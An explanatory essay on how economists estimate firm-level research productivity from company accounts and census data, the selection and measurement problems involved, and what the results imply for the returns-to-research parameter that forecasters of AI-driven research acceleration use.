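# Firm-level estimates of research productivity and their selection problems

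## What firm-level research productivity means and why AI forecasters use it

Research productivity is how much progress a given amount of research yields. Economists estimate it for whole economies, for single technologies such as computer chips, and for individual firms. For a firm, they ask how much more it achieves if it doubles its research, and whether that yield is falling. They may measure the firm's progress by its growth in sales, jobs, output per worker or market value, or by its number of patents.

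The question matters because research spending by US firms has roughly tripled since 1977, while growth in sales per worker has stayed fairly flat, as Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) show in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Either research has become less effective or something else is holding growth back. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, blame falling research productivity for the slowdown in American manufacturing, since firms there did not cut their research. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, also studied manufacturing but concluded that research has become more effective. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from economists using similar words for different quantities.

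### The idea production function

Most of the work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which studies measure in different ways, such as transistors per chip, bushels per acre or a firm's sales. R is the research input, usually a number of researchers. α is a constant that sets the scale.

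The exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage rise in the growth rate that goes with a 1% rise in research input at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, the growth rate less than doubles, for instance because some researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.75, it rises by a factor of about 1.7. The value of λ is unsettled. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study in the field, sets λ to 1 for its main results and notes that one theorist has considered values above 1.

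The other exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can keep A growing at a constant rate for ever, as in Paul Romer's growth model of 1990. If β is above zero, research productivity falls by about β percent for every 1% rise in A. With λ at 1, a quick estimate of β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which A grows. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year, so Bloom and colleagues put β for chips at 7/35, or 0.2. For the US economy as a whole they got 3.4. Research productivity in chips fell fast because the industry kept adding researchers and kept advancing. Each doubling now takes much more research, but β is low because the fall in research productivity was small relative to the growth in chip density.

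When A and R both grow at steady rates, λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, so technology grows λ/β times as fast as research input. Erdil and colleagues call this ratio, r, the returns to research effort, though "feedback parameter" better describes how AI forecasters use it.

### Three quantities with similar names

A firm's accounts contain neither λ nor β. What economists get out of firm data is one of three other quantities.

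Research productivity in the strict sense, which Bloom and colleagues use, is a firm's growth rate divided by its effective number of researchers. The effective number is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so a firm that spends $20 million when such workers earn $200,000 has 100 effective researchers, even if half the money went on equipment. Fort and colleagues use the same phrase for a different measure, patents per research dollar.

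The research elasticity, η (eta), is the percentage rise in a firm's output or patents that goes with a 1% rise in its own research input. At an elasticity of 0.02, a firm that doubles its research ends up with output about 1.4% higher. It is tempting to read η as an estimate of λ, and Fort and colleagues warn against it: λ describes what happens when research grows in the aggregate, η what happens when one firm does more. (To add to the confusion, Ando and colleagues write the elasticity as β.)

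The marginal return is the extra output from one more dollar of research stock, and it equals η times output divided by the stock. Economists calculate the stock by adding up a firm's past research spending, written down each year at an assumed obsolescence rate, commonly 15%.

An invented manufacturer of pumps, observed at two dates, shows how far apart these can drift. Wages and prices stay the same throughout.

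| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $1,000m | $2,000m |
| Sales growth per year | 5% | 5% |
| Research spending per year | $20m | $80m |
| Effective researchers | 100 | 400 |
| Research stock | $100m | $400m |
| Research productivity (growth per 100 researchers) | 5 points | 1.25 points |
| Research elasticity | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Marginal return per dollar of stock | $0.20 | $0.20 |

Between the two dates, research productivity fell by three quarters, the elasticity doubled and the marginal return stayed the same. At the earlier date, a 1% rise in the stock costs $1 million and adds $0.2 million to sales; at the later date, it costs $4 million and adds $0.8 million. All of this is compatible with four times as many researchers producing the same 5% growth. The elasticities in the table are assumptions. Economists can't measure an elasticity from one firm at one date, so they have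 to infer it by comparing many firms, or the same firms over many years.

Real data show a similar split. Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling in most listed firms, while Ando and colleagues found the elasticity and the marginal return both rising in US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. Ando and colleagues also argue that if research were yielding 8 to 10% less every year, managers should have noticed and cut back, yet companies kept spending more. This is a fair objection to the claim that a falling ratio means research no longer pays. It is a weaker objection to the ratio itself, because a manager deciding whether to spend another dollar cares about the marginal return, and the pump maker's marginal return held up while its research productivity collapsed.

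### From national totals to firms

Bloom and colleagues begin with national figures. Since the 1930s, the effective number of US researchers has risen 23-fold while productivity growth has slipped somewhat, so research productivity for the whole economy has fallen by a factor of 41. Several economists had argued in the late 1990s that such totals can mislead, because a growing economy makes more kinds of product and spreads its researchers across them. If the numbers of researchers and products both double, each product has as many researchers as before and can improve as fast as before. Research has not become harder, but the national ratio of growth to researchers has halved.

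Testing whether this happened requires data from below the national level. One approach is to study single technologies, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips, crops, new drugs, and deaths from cancer and heart disease. They chose cases where they could match a measure of progress to a measure of research, so the sample was not random. Erdil and colleagues recount that they dropped the falling price of light because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and it was unclear whose research to count. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an essay in the economics of innovation newsletter What's New Under the Sun, describes the move to firm data as a response to the worry that the chosen cases are unusual. The spreading-out argument also applies to single technologies, because if more and more companies make chips, research per company may not have risen.

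Firm-level data partly addresses both worries. It covers thousands of firms in many industries, which differ in how much they spend on research and when they raise or cut that spending. Statistical comparisons need this variation. But the measure of new ideas is cruder, because a company's sales can grow when it enters a new market without any new idea. The hope in What's New Under the Sun is that such accidents even out over thousands of observations, which requires that they have not become more or less common over the decades. It treats the firm data as persuasive mainly in combination with the case studies.

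One of the two sources that American studies rely on is Compustat, a commercial database of the accounts of publicly listed companies, including their sales, employment, market value and reported research spending. Bloom and colleagues found 15,128 firms in it that had reported some research spending since 1980. Listed firms that report research are larger than most firms and more often in manufacturing. They also account for a shrinking share of American invention. Fort and colleagues could match 63% of domestic patents to Compustat firms around 1980 and 55% by the mid-2010s.

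The alternative is to use confidential surveys by the US Census Bureau, which in recent decades has asked some 40,000 businesses a year about their research. Researchers with approved projects can link the answers to the Bureau's register of nearly all private employers and, through it, to patents and the output of individual factories. The register is far more complete than Compustat, and its firms held 89% of domestic patents at the start of the period and 85% at the end. The research surveys don't have this large advantage over Compustat, because the firms that answered them held 65% of patents at first and 59% later. A study that needs actual research spending therefore gains less coverage than the register's figures suggest. The surveys include small and unlisted firms, but they concentrated on large manufacturers until 1992, and Ando and colleagues had to reweight the later answers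 to keep the mix of firms comparable.

### Why AI forecasters want these numbers

AI forecasters turned to this literature for estimates of r. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. If such systems come to do all of AI research, better software will mean a larger or more able research workforce. If that workforce grows in proportion to the quality of AI software, A, then replacing R with A in the idea production function makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up when r is above 1, because λ then exceeds β, slows down when r is below 1, and keeps a steady pace when r is exactly 1. Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as an example, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality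 then takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast within about a year and a half, unless something else limits it. The most obvious possible limit is computing power, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical model of the singularity's timing, uses the same values of λ and β as an illustration. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, uses this literature to forecast how capable AI systems will become.

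The evidence behind those values is thin. They are averages over three subfields of AI research, with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, and for two of the three the 90% interval reaches below 1. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, the opposite of stepping on toes, though growth in computing power over the same years may account for part of this effect. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates require AI companies' own figures on how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and only a handful of companies have such figures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats research on ordinary software as the most relevant proxy. Estimates from thousands of firms elsewhere in the economy offer another comparison. With λ at 1, the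 values of β that Bloom and colleagues report for listed firms over three decades imply an r of about 0.9 when progress is measured by sales, 0.6 by employment and 1.1 by market value, so the choice of measure can determine whether r is above 1. Their research input includes equipment as well as people, which makes r higher than it would be for researchers alone.

### Four doubts about firm-level estimates

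Even an accurate firm-level estimate of research productivity may not describe research in general, because of how firms are selected into the data and how they affect one another.

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only firms that lasted or succeeded long enough to be observed. In their main sample, Bloom and colleagues keep a firm only if they can follow it for two consecutive decades, and they leave out decades in which it shrank. A company that spent heavily on research and went bankrupt after four years is therefore missing, which makes research look more rewarding than it was. The effect on the trend in research productivity is harder to guess. Many companies enter a database of listed firms because they have done exceptionally well, and when their growth slows, as it usually does, the slowdown looks like falling research productivity.

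A composition shift is a change in an average caused by a change in which firms it includes. Fort and colleagues show that manufacturers obtained most American patents in the 1970s but less than a third by the 2010s. An average over all patenting firms therefore covers a rather different set of industries at the end of that period than at the start, and it can rise or fall even if no firm changes.

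Business stealing is growth that one firm gains by taking customers from another. VisiCalc led the market for personal-computer spreadsheets until Lotus Development released a better program in 1983, which soon replaced it. An estimate based on Lotus's accounts would attribute all the resulting sales to its research, including those taken from VisiCalc.

The last doubt concerns the gap between the private return to research, which goes to the firm that pays for it, and the social return, which also includes gains and losses to others. Business stealing pushes the private return above the social one. Spillovers, the benefits of a firm's research to others who do not pay for it, have the opposite effect, as when a discovery in a remote branch of materials science improves computer chips. A forecaster who wants to know how fast a whole field will advance needs to count both effects, but a single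 firm's accounts record only its own gains.

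## Computing research productivity firm by firm

Computing a firm's research productivity requires little more than two decades of its accounts and a wage series. In the 2020 *American Economic Review* version of their study, Bloom and colleagues set out the procedure that others have copied. The arithmetic is easy, but the economist must judge which firms and years to count, and then what the result implies for β and r.

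### From company accounts to a ratio

For each listed firm, Bloom and colleagues average annual growth in inflation-adjusted sales over a decade to limit the effect of any one unusual year. They do the same for employment, market value and sales per worker. The periods they use are the 1980s, the 1990s, 2000 to 2007 and 2010 to 2015, leaving out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009.

They convert research spending into effective researchers by dividing it by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. Using a wage rather than a general price index affects the result. If a firm grows at a steady rate and keeps 100 researchers for thirty years while their pay rises 2% a year faster than prices, its research spending after inflation rises by about 80%. Using that figure as the input would lead to the conclusion that research productivity had fallen, although the same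 number of people had produced the same growth. Dividing by the wage gives 100 effective researchers throughout.

Three rules decide what enters the sample. A decade counts only if the accounts provide at least three annual growth rates for it. Average growth over the decade must also be positive. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for this rule, that innovating does not make a firm shrink and that negative research productivity has no meaning in its framework. Finally, the firm must have usable figures for both growth and research in two consecutive decades, so that a change can be computed. Of the 15,128 firms that reported some research, 1,712 remain when the outcome is sales and the comparison spans two decades, and 149 when it spans four. The large declines remain when the rule on positive growth is relaxed,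 but that alone does not settle whether the sample is biased.

Suppose a firm's sales grow by 6% a year in the 1990s, when it has 100 effective researchers, and by 4% a year in the 2000s, when it has 200. Growth per researcher falls from 0.06 percentage points to 0.02, so research productivity falls by a factor of 3. The annual rate of decline is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, divided by the ten years between the midpoints of the two decades, or 11%. The doubling of research accounts for a factor of 2, so research productivity would have halved even if the firm had kept growing at 6%. The slower growth accounts for the other factor of 1.5.

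Constant research productivity is therefore a demanding standard. To meet it, the firm would have had to grow by 12% a year in the second decade. But Bloom and colleagues set out to test growth models such as Romer's, which predict that twice as many researchers can sustain twice the growth rate.

Bloom and colleagues average across firms by weighting each one by its median number of effective researchers over the decades, so a company with a large laboratory counts for more than one with a handful of engineers. In the sample that spans three decades of sales, they report exactly the same average when every firm has equal weight.

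### Why sales and jobs stand in for ideas

Sales are an odd measure of ideas, but the case for using them rests partly on evidence. A firm's stock market value tends to jump on news that it has won a patent, and firms with more patents go on to add more sales and workers.

The rest of the case comes from standard models of how better and worse firms share a market. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make pumps can undercut its rivals and hire more people. It expands until an extra worker there adds no more than a worker elsewhere, or until its price has fallen far enough to cancel out the advantage. The idea therefore makes the firm larger. In the simplest of these models, it doesn't change sales per worker, because people can change employers, which evens out wages, and wages move in line with sales per worker. So in theory sales per worker is the least suitable of the four outcomes, although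 it becomes somewhat informative if firms have fixed overhead staff. Bloom and colleagues include it partly as a check, since sales and employment can grow for reasons unrelated to new ideas.

Their result also depends partly on how they define an idea. They count ideas as proportional improvements, so a steady flow of ideas produces steady percentage growth. By this definition, a firm that adds $50 million of sales every year is producing fewer and fewer ideas. The economists concede that a more accurate title for their study might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Fort and colleagues, who count patents instead of proportional improvements, find that American researchers have become more productive.

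### Results for listed American firms

Bloom and colleagues report twelve sets of results, one for each combination of outcome and time span.

| Outcome | Decades | Firms | Growth in effective researchers, per year | Research productivity fell by a factor of | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 2 | 1,712 | 6.8% | 3.9 | 13.6% |
| Sales | 3 | 469 | 6.7% | 9.2 | 11.1% |
| Sales | 4 | 149 | 8.7% | 40.3 | 12.3% |
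| Market value | 2 | 1,124 | 8.0% | 3.4 | 12.2% |
| Market value | 3 | 335 | 5.6% | 6.3 | 9.2% |
| Market value | 4 | 125 | 6.9% | 14.0 | 8.8% |
| Employment | 2 | 1,395 | 8.0% | 2.8 | 10.3% |
| Employment | 3 | 319 | 6.9% | 18.2 | 14.5% |
| Employment | 4 | 101 | 8.8% | 31.5 | 11.5% |
| Sales per worker | 2 | 1,444 | 6.4% | 2.2 | 7.9% |
| Sales per worker | 3 | 337 | 2.4% | 2.5 | 4.5% |
| Sales per worker | 4 | 109 | 3.1% | 3.5 | 4.2% |

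Research productivity fell in all twelve cases. The decline averages 10% a year, and at that pace a firm needs about 20 times as many researchers after thirty years to grow as fast as it did at the start. The decline is by far the smallest when measured using sales per worker.

Research productivity fell at these firms both because they took on more researchers and because they grew more slowly. Subtracting the growth in researchers from the fall in research productivity in the table gives a rough estimate of how fast the firms' own growth was declining. In the two-decade sales sample, that leaves 6.8 of the 13.6 points, so slower sales growth accounts for half of the fall. In the four-decade sample, it accounts for about 30%. The share is smaller still for the American economy as a whole, where most of the fall came from the rise in researchers. When growth holds steady while research multiplies,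 it is natural to suspect that ideas have become harder to find. A slowdown at a once fast-growing company could have more explanations, such as a saturated market, a new competitor or the normal end of rapid early growth.

Research productivity also varied widely across firms around these averages, rather than falling at a uniform 10% a year. In the two-decade sales sample, it rose at 22% of firms (nearly 380). The share was 12% over three decades and 15% over four, although the four-decade figure represents only about 22 firms. Only 3% to 5% of firms, depending on the span, had roughly constant research productivity, meaning that it changed by less than 1% a year in either direction.

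In their study of computer chips, Bloom and colleagues divided the growth in chip density by the whole industry's research and found that research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. When they counted only Intel's research, it fell 347-fold. Intel was three years old in 1971, and its small research budget later became one of the industry's largest. But the whole industry produced the growth in chip density, so the Intel figure compares one company's research with an industry's output. Erdil and colleagues note that in a young field, a narrow measure of research can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Firm-level studies remove the mismatch by comparing each company's research with its own growth, but the problem of the low base remains.

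Firm data do not fully rule out the spreading-out argument, because a company can spread its researchers over more products too, as when a pump maker moves into valves and compressors. Bloom and colleagues list this possibility among the ways their interpretation could be wrong, along with heavier regulation and defensive research, which a company does to protect its existing position.

### American manufacturers in the census

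To cover unlisted companies as well, Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with confidential Census Bureau data. They linked research surveys to the Census of Manufactures, which covers around 250,000 factories and other sites, using the censuses of 1982, 1992, 2002 and 2012. A firm had to report both shipments and some research spending to be included. According to the appendix, this left about 1,300 firms and 2,700 observations, or roughly two per firm, which means few firms can have long histories.

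Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in this sample fell by 7.8% a year, a rate that halves it in about nine years. Among listed firms, research productivity measured by sales fell faster, by 11% to 14% a year.

The surveys also record how many scientists and engineers each firm employs on research. When the economists used this head count instead of spending divided by a wage, they found that research productivity fell 6% a year. This is probably the most reassuring of their checks, because errors in the wage series cannot affect it and buying more expensive equipment does not raise the count. But a head count weights a new graduate and a leading chemist equally, whereas spending gives more weight to people who earn more.

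Unlike company accounts, the census figures also include the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. Responding is compulsory, and the Bureau compares large firms' answers with their tax returns. Managers of listed companies may be less candid about research in their accounts if they hope to impress investors. But the census leaves out what American firms do abroad, while Compustat includes it. If a manufacturer moved its factories to Mexico and kept its laboratory in Ohio, its American shipments would slow while its American research did not, and its research productivity in the census would fall without any change in the quality of its ideas. Compustat's worldwide accounts avoid this problem and also show a decline, which is some evidence that the decline in the census isn't only due to production moving abroad.

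### Germany and China

The United States led the world in technology for the whole period, and its growth after the Second World War was exceptionally fast, so a later decline in its research productivity might just be a return to normal. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, tested whether the pattern held elsewhere by applying almost the same rules to firms in Germany and China.

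Their German data come from an annual innovation survey that covered 64,902 firms between 1992 and 2017. These firms are much smaller than the American ones, with a median of 31 employees. Participation is voluntary and few firms kept answering for long enough, so the largest usable sample has 1,317 firms. Most of the German firms have no listed shares and therefore no market value, so the economists used sales of new products and services as the fourth outcome. The Chinese data cover 3,947 companies listed on the domestic stock market between 2001 and 2019, with a median of 1,775 employees.

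The table sets their results beside the two-decade results for American listed firms. Each figure is the annual change in research productivity.

| Outcome | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | −13.6% | −7.8% | −27.3% |
| Employment | −10.3% | −7.0% | −15.4% |
| Sales per worker | −7.9% | −2.4% | −23.1% |
| Market value | −12.2% | n/a | −29.3% |
| Sales of new products | n/a | −3.7% | n/a |

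The four German figures show an average decline of 5.2% a year, which halves research productivity in about 13 years. Boeing and Hünermund describe this as very close to the American rate, but they are comparing it with the 13-year half-life for the whole American economy. The German declines are smaller than those for American listed firms on every outcome measured in both countries, and less than a third as large for sales per worker. The American census results are a closer match, since research productivity there also fell by 7.8% a year and the sample also includes unlisted firms. Weighting also affects the German results. If every firm counts equally, the decline looks milder than in the United States, and Boeing and Hünermund take this to suggest that large companies with large research budgets drive the German average.

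Research productivity at the Chinese firms fell by an average of 23.8% a year, halving every three years. Most of this decline comes from growth in the number of effective researchers, which rose by more than 21% a year, or about 8.5-fold in a decade. A company that had been growing by 10% a year would have had to reach 85% a year to keep its research productivity constant, and no large company sustains that rate. When research expands this fast, measured productivity is almost bound to collapse, whether or not ideas are getting harder to find. Boeing and Hünermund warn against extrapolating from the average because the decline slowed to 7.3% a year between the first and second halves of the 2010s.

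The replication makes it unlikely that the American result is peculiar to Compustat or to US history. It provides little evidence about flaws in the method, because it uses the same method, including the exclusion of firms that shrank.

### From the fall in research productivity to β and r

The invented firm's research productivity fell by 11% a year while its sales grew by 5% a year on average. Dividing 11% by 5% gives a β of about 2.2 and, with λ at 1, an r of about 0.45.

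For listed firms, the values in the table below come from the samples that span three decades. The first β uses Bloom and colleagues' standard wage series, except that the figure for the whole economy is 3.1, from the published article, which Erdil and colleagues cite, rather than 3.4, from the working paper. The second β comes from the appendix, where Bloom and colleagues let wages grow one percentage point a year faster. They had good reason to try this, because the average graduate may become less exceptional as more people go to college, and average graduate pay then understates how much the pay of an equally able researcher has risen.

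| Measure of progress | β | r | β with faster wage growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Market value | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Employment | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Sales per worker | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Whole economy | 3.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

A one-point change in assumed wage growth can move r from one side of 1 to the other, as it does for sales per worker, and so can the choice of outcome. Boeing and Hünermund do not report how fast their firms grew, so their results do not provide a comparable β for Germany or China.

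For a firm, r has a fairly concrete meaning. If a company always spends the same share of its sales on researchers, and their pay stays constant, its research staff grows in step with its sales. With a β of 1.1, each doubling of sales then lowers the company's growth rate by about 7%, for example from 10% a year to 9.3%. With a β of 0.9, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7%. Growth keeps slowing in the first case and keeps accelerating in the second, but an observer would struggle to tell them apart over a decade or two.

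The estimate of r depends even more on the method of calculation than on the outcome measured. A shortcut that Erdil and colleagues call the naive method divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research, which equals r if both rates are steady. For the whole economy it gives 0.27, close to the published 0.32. But for listed firms, a β of 1.1 and a fall in research productivity of 11.1% a year imply that sales in the three-decade sample grew by about 10% a year. Research grew by 6.7%, so the naive r is 1.5 instead of 0.9. The same calculation gives roughly 1.8 for market value, 1.2 for employment and 1.7 for sales per worker.

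The two methods give different answers because these firms' growth was slowing. The β calculation attributes the whole slowdown to ideas becoming harder to find, while the naive method ignores it. If the companies slowed down mainly because they had entered the sample during a period of exceptionally fast growth, then β is too high and the true r lies between the two answers. The conclusion from the firm data that r for sales is below 1 therefore depends on an assumption about why successful companies slow down.

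The formula that Erdil and colleagues attribute to Bloom and colleagues also introduces a smaller error, because its denominator is the rise in A from the start of one period to the start of the next. The invented firm grew by 6% a year over that interval, so the formula gives a β of 1.8 and an r of 0.55, while solving the idea production function exactly gives 2.3 and 0.44. The error is only a few percent for the American economy, where the decades compared are most of a century apart, but it can be larger for a firm, where they may be adjacent. Erdil and colleagues advise against using the formula at all.

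Part of the gap between firms and the whole economy comes from a difference in units. The national figure measures A by productivity, and a 1% rise in a firm's productivity usually raises its sales by more than 1%. Suppose customers buy 4% more pumps when the price falls by 1%. If a firm becomes 1% more productive and passes the saving on, its sales revenue rises by about 3%, some of it at its rivals' expense. The firm therefore progresses three times as fast when measured by sales as when measured by productivity, but the trend in its research productivity is the same. Measuring by sales thus makes its β a third as large and its r three times as large. On that assumption, an r of 0.9 for sales corresponds to 0.3 for productivity, which is almost exactly the national value. The 4% is an illustration, and the true response varies by market, but comparing an r based on sales with one based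 on productivity requires converting the units first.

The assumption that λ equals 1 matters less. Bloom and colleagues defend it by arguing that economists have not agreed on a better value, that research spending already allows for differences in talent, and that another λ would change only the size of the trend. With λ at 0.75, extra researchers count for less, so research productivity falls less and β is smaller. For sales over three decades, r falls only from 0.9 to about 0.8.

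All of these values also assume that research makes firms grow. Dividing growth by the number of researchers cannot test this, since the ratio would fall just as steeply if firms had kept hiring researchers who achieved nothing. Erdil and colleagues tested the assumption on the national data and could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity growth (p = 0.13). The number of researchers and productivity had both risen so smoothly since 1948 that 67 years of data were about as informative for separating λ from β as three independent observations. Firm-level data offer far more variation because thousands of firms raise and cut their research at different times, but averaging each firm's ratio does not use this variation.

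## Choosing measures of output and of research spending

The choice of outcome can move r from one side of 1 to the other, partly because every outcome also responds to events unrelated to research. An event that lifts growth in the earlier decade makes research productivity appear to fall further than it did, while one that lifts growth in the later decade hides part of the fall.

### Sales, employment and sales per worker

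A firm's sales can rise because an idea makes its product cheaper or better, but they also rise in a boom, after a rival closes, or when the firm buys another company. Suppose two pump makers merge, each with sales of $500 million and 50 researchers. The buyer's accounts show sales doubling, which over a decade amounts to growth of 7% a year, even if neither firm's pumps improved. The growth happens once but the extra researchers stay, so research productivity seems to collapse in the next decade. Bronwyn Hall's *Measuring the Returns to R&D* (2007) deals with this by ending a firm's record wherever its figures jump and treating what follows as a new firm. This removes the false growth but shortens the histories, which is a problem for the method of Bloom and colleagues because it requires two consecutive decades of data from each firm.

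As a measure of output, employment needs no adjustment for prices, but it understates the results of labour-saving research. If a new machine lets 83 people at a pump maker do the work of 100, and demand for pumps does not rise, the firm cuts 17 jobs and its measured output falls even though the research succeeded. The understatement is greatest in mature markets, where demand grows little.

Outsourcing also reduces employment and inflates sales per worker. A pump maker with 1,000 workers and sales of $200 million might start buying the castings that 300 of those workers used to make. Employment falls by 30% and sales per worker rise from $200,000 to about $286,000, without any innovation. If outsourcing spread over the decades, employment would overstate the fall in research productivity and sales per worker would understate it. Bloom and colleagues' results for listed firms differ in this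 direction. Over three decades, research productivity fell about ten percentage points a year faster when measured by employment than by sales per worker. The two samples contain different firms, and faster growth in researchers in the employment sample explains 4.5 of those points. Outsourcing might explain some of the rest.

### Revenue productivity and physical productivity

Total factor productivity is output divided by a weighted combination of the firm's inputs, which are labour, buildings and machinery, and ideally materials. Counting purchased materials, such as castings, as an input accounts for outsourcing, but Hall had to leave them out of her estimates for listed firms.

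Deciding what counts as output is harder. For a pump maker, physical productivity is the number of pumps made per unit of input. Company accounts record revenue, so economists usually calculate revenue productivity, which also depends on the price of each pump. The table shows two cases for an invented firm whose only input is labour. In the first, its engineers redesign the pump so that each worker makes 20% more pumps, and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, who buy about 4% more for each 1% cut in price. In the second, a competitor closes and the firm simply charges more.

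| | Before | After the redesign | After a rival closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps sold | 10,000 | 20,700 | 10,000 |
| Workers | 100 | 173 | 100 |
| Price per pump | $1,000 | $833 | $1,200 |
| Sales | $10.0m | $17.3m | $12.0m |
| Pumps per worker | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Sales per worker | $100,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |

The redesign raises total sales and employment by 73% each and leaves sales per worker unchanged, as the simplest models predict. In the case where nobody had an idea, sales per worker rise by 20%.

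Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries in which they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Producers with high physical productivity tended to charge less, as the pump maker does after its redesign, while those with high revenue productivity tended to charge more. Earlier research on which producers survive had relied on revenue productivity, so it did not separate the effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and it understated both.

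Revenue productivity understates the gains from research that lowers costs, at least where competition forces prices down, and overstates progress where firms gain the power to raise prices. If markups, the gap between price and cost, have risen over the decades, they have hidden some of the fall in research productivity. Higher prices do not always distort the measure, though, because customers may be paying for a better product. Hall accepts revenue as the right basis for measuring what research earns the firm, since lower costs and better products both raise its profits. She warns against using it to measure the benefit to society.

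Economists estimate quantity by dividing revenue by a price index, and the choice of index can reverse the result. During the 1980s, the index for American manufacturers' shipments fell by 33%, mainly because it allowed for the improving quality of computers. The index for the whole economy rose by about 50% (Hall 1993, *Industrial Research during the 1980s*). If a company had the same dollar sales at the start and end of the decade, its measured output would grow by half using the first index and shrink by a third using the second.

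Researchers count towards both research spending and employment, so hiring them immediately lowers measured productivity, whatever they later discover. Hall cites estimates that this double counting reduces the research elasticity by 0.02 to 0.09, which is large given that the elasticity was only about 0.05 among listed manufacturers in the late 1980s.

### The stock market's price for research

Investors pay for the profits they expect, so a promising drug can raise a company's market value years before it has any sales. Market value also depends on interest rates and on how much risk investors will bear. Hall estimated that shareholders in research-performing firms required a return of 10.7% a year in the early 1980s and 8.6% in the late 1980s. A company expected to pay out $10 million a year forever would be worth $93 million at the first rate and $116 million at the second, an increase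 of about a quarter with no change in its prospects.

Zvi Griliches, a Harvard economist, proposed a way to separate research from a company's other assets in *Market Value, R&D, and Patents* (1981). In its simplest form, the equation is:

market value = q × physical assets + γ × research stock

Market value here includes debt as well as shares. The coefficient q is what investors pay for a dollar of physical assets, and γ (gamma) is what they pay for a dollar of research stock. Economists estimate both by comparing many firms in the same year. If γ is 1, research has added as much to the firm's value as it cost. If γ is above 1, the firm would gain from more research. If γ is below 1, either the research has earned less than the firm expected or it has lost value faster than the assumed 15% a year.

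Hall estimated the two coefficients for American manufacturers in each year from 1971 to 1990. Over the 1980s, the price of a dollar of physical assets doubled from about 0.6 to 1.2, while the price of a dollar of research fell from about 1.5 to 0.4. For a firm with $1,000 million of physical assets and a research stock of $200 million, these prices give a value of $900 million at the start of the decade and $1,280 million at the end. Research accounts for a third of the first figure and 6% of the second.

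The same example shows a weakness of market value as an outcome measure. The firm's value grew by 3.6% a year although it owned only what it had owned before. Growth of this kind in the 1980s makes the later fall in research productivity look steeper than it was.

Economists were therefore debating an apparent decline in the returns to research 27 years before Bloom and colleagues published theirs. Hall ruled out the cost of funds as the cause, because the yearly cost to a firm of holding a dollar of research stock barely changed, from about 26 cents in the early 1980s to 24 cents in the late 1980s. In electrical equipment and computing, investors valued research about as highly as physical assets in 1982, and 80% to 100% lower by 1984. In chemicals and machinery the price of research rose, and in pharmaceuticals it mostly stayed above 1. Hall concluded that research at electrical and computer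 firms was going out of date faster, as foreign and new domestic competitors entered, copied successful products and shortened the life of each model. She attributed the rise in the price of physical assets to restructuring, which had removed excess capacity from manufacturing.

Faster obsolescence lowers γ if the economist doesn't account for it. A firm that spends $15 million a year on research has a stock of $100 million if research loses 15% of its value each year, and $50 million if it loses 30%. An economist who assumes 15% when the truth is 30% will find investors paying 50 cents for each dollar of measured stock, because the true stock is half as large.

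In the published discussion of Hall's paper, the economist Adam Jaffe doubted that obsolescence could account for such a large drop. He also pointed out that the price of research is inferred from a regression. If investors turned against computer makers for some unrelated reason, the estimated price would fall, because computer makers do a lot of research. Robert Hall objected that patent owners had been winning in court since the start of the 1980s, which should have made research more valuable to the firms that paid for it.

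Engineers kept doubling chip density about every two years while investors were placing little value on electronics firms' research. Across all of Hall's firms, the elasticity of sales with respect to research also rose, from about 0.01 in the early 1980s to 0.05 in the late 1980s. The market value of research depends on how much of the benefit a firm's owners can keep, and competition can reduce that share while customers continue to benefit.

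Later estimates confirm the fall but also show a recovery. The table gives those from Hall's 2007 study, which express the price of research relative to that of physical assets. A value of 1 means investors valued the two equally.

| Period | Relative price of research | Same, with a linear approximation | Obsolescence per year implied by the first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 25% |
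| 1979–83 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 24% |
| 1984–88 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 35% |
| 1989–93 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 35% |
| 1994–98 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 26% |
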